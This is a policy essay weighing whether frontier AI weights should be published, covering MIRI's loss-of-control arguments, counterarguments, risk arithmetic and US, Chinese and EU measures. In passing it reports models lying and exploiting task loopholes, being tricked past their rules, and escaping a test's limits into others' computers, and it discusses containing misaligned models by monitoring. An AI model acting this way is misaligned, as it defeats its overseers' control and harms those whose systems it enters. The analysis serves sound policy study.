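Scher and colleagues start from how developers train models. An automated process adjusts up to trillions of weights until the model behaves well in training. Nobody can read the resulting weights well enough to say why the model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Developers don't write a model's goals into its code, and nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal.

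A model might behave well in training because of goals that would make it behave very differently elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. They expect a superintelligence trained to be helpful to end up with similarly strange aims and to see little use in keeping humans around.

Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still trick leading models into breaking their rules, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent it. The hardest problems may appear only when a system is too powerful for people to recover from its failure. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to a space probe whose defects show up only after launch.

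Kraus finds the case unproven. He argues that, unlike evolution, AI development is overseen by engineers who can pause it, test the results and make changes. He also sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first that could overpower humanity. Without such a break, developers could use each generation of AI to help align the next. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve alignment, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a real risk, but it does not rule out a system that is both useful and safe enough to trust.

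Events in 2026 give MIRI some support. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds and uses the Hugging Face attack as its main example. Sourbut writes that AI systems have already broken out of containment and into other people's computers, but that full escape and infiltration by an AI insider remain hypothetical. The attack showed that OpenAI, a leading company, could not keep its models within the limits of a test. It is weaker evidence that the models had lasting goals of their own, because they were looking for the test's answers and OpenAI had deliberately weakened their refusals.

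In *The Open-Weight Problem*, Kim quotes another study, which points the other way. Researchers added documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training data, and the model's misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. Part of the improvement lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit. Documents about misbehaving AI made the model's behaviour worse.

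Kim suggests that alignment instilled this early might be harder, though not impossible, to remove from an open model. If so, it would help most when users damage a model's training by accident. The study does show that developers can influence a model's tendencies more than a pure pessimist would expect. But the rate was still 9%, and a good score on today's tests is weak evidence of how a system would behave elsewhere if it could recognise a test.

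### Whether closing the weights would help

None of this yet shows that openness is the problem. Alexander observes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open models would not be undermining control that the big companies already have.

MIRI's own researchers seem to agree that closing the weights would do little by itself to prevent loss of control. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of misuse as low under a US national project and high under the present light-touch approach, but they rated the risk of loss of control as high under both. The ratings are coarse, and a national project would bring an arms race that might cancel out some of the benefit of secrecy. Still, the ratings suggest that secrecy reduces the risk of misuse far more than the risk of loss of control.

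In a simple model, open release adds less risk the more likely closed developers are to lose control of their own models. Suppose a thousand outside groups run an open model, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing control of it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. If *c* is the chance that closed developers lose control of their own models that year, and the two risks are independent, open release raises the overall chance of loss of control by about (1 − *c*) × 10 percentage points.

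| Chance that closed developers lose control | Chance that anyone does, with open release | Added by open release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 9.9 points |
| 10% | 19.0% | 9.0 points |
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| 95% | 95.5% | 0.5 points |

The more pessimistic someone is about closed developers, the less they should expect to gain from closing the weights. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If *c* were that high, open release would add only 0.05 percentage points to the risk. This calculation uses invented figures and treats an outsider's failure as being as bad as a company's, which probably exaggerates the danger from open models because they are less capable.

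A company might also keep a misaligned model under control by monitoring it and limiting its access, and still get useful work out of it. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work with very capable systems. If it did, publishing the weights would be especially dangerous, because outsiders would get the misaligned model without those precautions. This is the strongest loss-of-control argument specifically against open release.

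Any added risk of loss of control has to be weighed against the help open weights give alignment researchers outside the companies, which was one of Greenblatt's main reasons for accepting release. Closing the weights could leave the companies' own precautions less well studied.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Alexander argues that if closed developers learn to align their models but open ones stay dangerous, the aligned models would have about six months to warn people and prepare a defence before open models caught up. Even after that, he expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers.

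The advantage of a six-month lead depends on the speed of progress. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models could handle doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.6 times for a three-month lead and 3.3 times for an eight-month lead. These advantages are useful but not overwhelming. If task lengths doubled every two months, a model six months ahead could handle tasks eight times as long, though people would have no more time than before to install the defences.

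The warning also depends on companies noticing a danger and admitting it. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Without such a requirement, Alexander's six months could pass before anyone outside the company knew of the danger.

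Barnett and Scher doubt that defences would be good enough even with a warning, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to stop. Scher and colleagues add that even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers may first have time to do great damage. Kraus is more hopeful, writing that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might prevent any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents might cooperate with each other instead of with people.

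The cost of hardware would slow a runaway open model too. Holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights in memory takes at least 20 H100 chips, which would cost about $625,000 at 2025 prices. Renting them at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $1,440 a day for each copy. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, similarly argues that matching a model's real-world performance takes the computing power and software to run it as well as the weights.

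The hardware requirement limits how fast copies could multiply, but it would not stop a company that already has the hardware from running one carelessly. A model good at hacking might also steal computing time instead of renting it. The requirement falls quickly too, since Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on consumer hardware catch up with a given frontier model within a year. By then, closed models should be further ahead, which is somewhat reassuring, but only if they are aligned.

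### An objection to building

MIRI's answer to Alexander is that nobody should train a dangerous model, even one whose weights would stay closed. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would cap the computation used in training, write, "We need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) takes a similar position on behalf of ControlAI. If governments adopted such a ban and it worked, nobody would have a superintelligence whose weights they could publish.

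This position is consistent, but it makes most of the case against open weights depend on the case against building such systems. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of alignment has little reason to be satisfied with a ban on release, because closed companies could still build the same systems. Open weights would still matter to that person, mainly because a halt is harder to enforce when many groups have strong models to build on. Someone who expects companies to solve alignment doesn't need a halt on these grounds, but would have to decide whether the companies' lead gave enough protection from careless users of open models.

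Only the intermediate view, that companies can contain models they cannot align, gives a direct reason to forbid release while allowing development. Holding that view requires a good deal of trust in the companies, which MIRI lacks.

MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some of the same foundations would be useful against loss of control. But when he asked whether powerful models should be open-source, his example was a model that might help someone create a biological weapon, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. That objection to release applies whether or not anyone learns to align AI.

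## Whether restriction could work, and what it would cost

A government persuaded by any of these arguments would still have to keep the weights from spreading. The United States cannot do this alone, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. An agreement with China could cover most of the developers that matter today, but it would not recover the models people have already downloaded.

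### Whom each restriction would stop

In early December 2026, by Raschka's count, the best open model, which was Chinese, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open model was 177 days behind. If only American companies stopped publishing weights, the lag would not change, because people could still download the Chinese model. If only Chinese companies stopped, the lag would grow by 84 days, to 177. Both countries would have to act to hold a capability back for longer than that.

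| Measure | Whom it would stop | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on using Chinese open models | Law-abiding American businesses | Chinese developers, users abroad, and Americans willing to break the law |
| US ban on publishing weights | American developers | Chinese developers and anyone who downloads their models |
| Controls on chip exports | Chinese developers planning large training runs | Developers with enough chips already, and most people running published models |
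| Agreement between the US and China | Developers in both countries | Developers elsewhere, and people who already have copies |

A ban on use would do little about pandemics or cybercrime, as Amodei argued in July. It makes more sense as a way to reduce reliance on Chinese models. According to thezvi, the White House believes that relying on them in important settings is itself a threat to national security. Better American models could also reduce that reliance. Neither approach would affect people elsewhere who download the same weights.

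A ban on publication would be easier to monitor than a limit on training, because a company can hide a training run but not a public release. But officials would discover a violation only once people were downloading the model, so the penalty would have to be large enough to deter the company from releasing it. In the United States, a developer could also challenge the ban in court, since judges have treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment. It is less clear that this protection extends to weights, because they are numbers that people don't write by hand and can't read.

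Amodei expects more from controls on chips. In his statement for Anthropic, he argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build models more powerful than America's. Chip controls would therefore also slow the training of models that American law can't reach. He concedes that distillation partly gets around the controls, because it takes much less computation than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, which is roughly where they are now.

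Some chips also reach China despite export controls. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, which a cluster of 2,000 could complete in about 58 days. Earlier experiments took more computing, and a near-frontier model would now need a larger run, but a few thousand smuggled chips could clearly be useful. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes December hearings at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. The US government has also been inconsistent, deciding in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China for a 25% fee.

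Chip controls might even encourage open release. A company with too few chips to serve a model to many users can still publish the weights and let others run it.

An international agreement is the only one of these measures that would stop both Chinese and American developers from publishing. It could require much less than MIRI's halt, such as a ban on releasing the weights of models able to help a novice cause a pandemic. Both governments could keep such models for themselves, and their companies could still sell hosted access. China would lose some of the influence it gains from giving models away, but no military capability. Even if China has its own reasons to cooperate on biological weapons, as Amodei suggests, the two governments would still have to agree on who would test the models and what would count as failing.

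### How laws and bills treat open weights

The main laws and bills on frontier AI stop short of a general ban on open weights. Two of the American bills, the *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which both reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, treat open models very differently.

| Law or bill | Status | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models from August 2026 | Fewer duties, except for models that pose "systemic risk" |
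| US export rule on model weights | Issued January 2025, withdrawal announced that May | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced July 2026, since revised | No exemption |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Outside the bill unless a company hosts the model |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b are below it, though the European Commission can designate a model on other grounds. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall of published weights could only end official distribution. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide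 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US Commerce Department's January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials exempted published weights because they judged that the economic and social benefits outweighed the risks at the time. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody planning to misuse AI would seek out a weaker model. Each strong open release would therefore have exempted more closed models, much as each release raises the baseline against which marginal risk is measured. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

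The July version of the FRONTIER Act also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered any of the three open models above. For larger models, the bill listed releasing the weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that had been hosting such a model would have to publish a new report, including any assessment of catastrophic risk, before or when it released the weights. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also need a published safety framework and yearly audits.

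The July bill would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued before the weights were released could keep them private. An order issued afterwards would extend to fine-tuned versions and to new models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so anyone else could keep running a downloaded copy. The bill might apply to a Chinese developer whose model Americans use, but an American court could do little to enforce it against a company with no staff or property in the United States.

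The bill's definition of catastrophic risk partly addressed the problem of developers citing each other's models to excuse their own. The definition excluded information that people could already find in similar form, but only if the source was "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse dangerous information by showing that another open model also gives it. However, the clause on weapons covered only assistance that "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from an existing open model counts as publicly available.

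Thezvi had not yet studied the whole bill when he wrote about it. He said the first analysis he saw accepted that the bill would not kill open source, but objected that a regulator could move the thresholds. The July text allowed the regulator only to raise them, which would release developers from the rules. He also argues more generally that no law can deal with catastrophic risk while letting anyone publish any model regardless of what officials decide.

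LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill pending in a House committee in early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues reported that by 4 December Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and that Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original, had not formally joined the new version. The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws.

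The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down AI systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers only companies that offer such a system as a hosted service or through a programming interface and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A large cloud company hosting someone else's open model could be covered, but a developer that only published the weights would not be. DeepSeek-V3 would probably fall below the $100 million threshold, since its final training run would cost about $8.4 million at $3 per chip-hour.

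The Homeland Security Secretary would update these definitions every year and would have to consider how companies make weights available. A later rule could therefore extend to open developers, who could not comply. thezvi replies that an administration that wanted such a ban already has other tools. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, has a practical reason to start with hosted models. In August he urged Congress to pass the bill within the year because closed models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

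Requiring approval before release would restrict open models more than either July bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal that would prohibit deployment, expressly including open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme. Hashim and colleagues describe two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, more than twice the longest frontier lag estimated in 2026.

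### Whether wide access helps defenders

The July letter's claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers' is most convincing for computer security. Nearly every organisation has to protect its own systems, and no company could vet all those organisations before an attack. Even Hugging Face, a well-known AI company, found that hosted models blocked its investigation. thezvi, who thinks little of the letter's safety claims, welcomed the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and other American companies were forming to build tools for defenders.

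Even in computing, defenders must fix flaws as well as find them. A model can identify a flaw in hours, but a hospital may run unpatched equipment for years, and an attacker with the same model needs only one unfixed flaw. Wide access therefore helps organisations that can act on what they find but may hurt others.

MIRI's researchers and Amodei both fear that biological attacks are harder to defend against. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei writes that defence against a pandemic virus would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first vaccines to pass large trials reached the public that December.

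With open models three to eight months behind the best closed ones, an open model could match a closed model's dangerous ability before a vaccine was ready, even if vaccine makers started work on the day the closed model first showed that ability. They would also have to guess which virus to prepare for.

Restricting access would also hinder defenders less in biology, because many of the most important ones are vaccine makers, public health agencies and DNA suppliers, which are few enough for a company to vet. Laboratories in poorer countries might wait longer for approval, though. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and better screening of DNA orders, work against many viruses at once and depend more on money and law than on who can download a model.

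This suggests restricting open models that are good at virology more tightly than those that are good at hacking. But a strong general model may be good at both, and a developer can't publish one skill without the other unless methods such as filtering and modular training improve.

### Concentrated power or surveillance

If nobody may publish near-frontier weights, a few companies and the governments that regulate them will control the best models. According to thezvi, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called concentration of power the main danger and access the defining question in a *Wall Street Journal* essay. thezvi objects that the essay assumes superintelligence will never arrive.

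Users of closed models can lose access by government order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. According to an opinion piece by Lieu, officials had concluded that the safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. He argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". Nobody could have taken an open model offline this way, which gives opponents a reason to fear open weights and users abroad, such as hospitals, a reason to prefer them.

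A law can let the government restrict models and still limit that power. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would have lapsed within 45 days. A final order would have lasted 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could have challenged it in court. These orders would have been the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. But one political appointee would still have decided whether to issue them.

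Open weights also do less to spread power than their supporters suggest, because they do not spread computing power. A copy of Kimi K3 needs at least 20 H100 chips, so a company with 100,000 H100s could run 5,000 copies, while many universities would struggle to run one. Public weights prevent a supplier from cutting users off, but they do not make users as powerful as the supplier. They also offer little protection against a state that trains its own model in secret, which is Amodei's greatest fear.

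thezvi argues that releasing dangerous models would itself end in concentrated power. If sufficiently advanced open models spread, he expects either that humans will lose control or that those who keep it will have to watch what everyone else does. At best this would mean some degree of "panopticon", and at worst an authoritarian dystopia. Withholding the model, he writes, would have left people much freer. He quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who thinks the US security establishment will never let every private individual pose a threat on the scale of a nation state.

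The comparison supports thezvi's position as long as only large companies can train dangerous models. A government trying to prevent release has to watch those companies, but after release it would have to watch anyone with suitable hardware to prevent misuse. Within about a year, that group could include owners of ordinary consumer machines.

But withholding weights may only postpone the choice. If training methods improve as fast as Scher and colleagues at MIRI assume, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $410,000 in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. Far more people could then train one, and governments would again be tempted to watch everyone. The delay is still valuable if societies use it to build defences.

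Governments can also respond without mass surveillance. If an open model can guide a novice through making a known virus, laws on DNA orders can still block one of the necessary steps. thezvi doubts that preparing for a few foreseeable threats will be enough once AI is sufficiently advanced. He may well be right about superintelligence, but his argument is weaker for models like those of 2026, whose dangers are narrower and easier to name.

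### Supervised access for researchers

Supervised access would preserve some of the research that open weights allow. Researchers would run their software on the developer's computers or at another secure site, and would take away the results but not the weights. The software could record the model's internal activity, alter a temporary copy of the weights, and test whether fine-tuning removes a safeguard.

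For the largest models, hosted access could be more useful than a download, because the host would supply the hardware. But the host would also see each experiment and could refuse it. Other scientists could not repeat the work after the developer retired the model, unless someone had a duty to preserve it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to preserve a model's weights and usage data, but only if it received an emergency order.

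The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a legal right of access might work. It would give independent auditors timely access to a large developer's records, staff and systems. The developer could require auditors to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking, but it could not tie their pay to the audit's result. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other.

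The auditors would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. An academic who suspected a danger the framework left out would have no right to investigate it. Congress could extend access to qualified researchers and let a public body choose them, so that developers could not exclude their critics. Even then, people nobody thought to approve would lose the chance to find something unexpected.

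Supervised access also doesn't help the many users who are not researchers. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own machines needs a copy of the weights, and if near-frontier releases were banned, it would have to use an older or weaker model.
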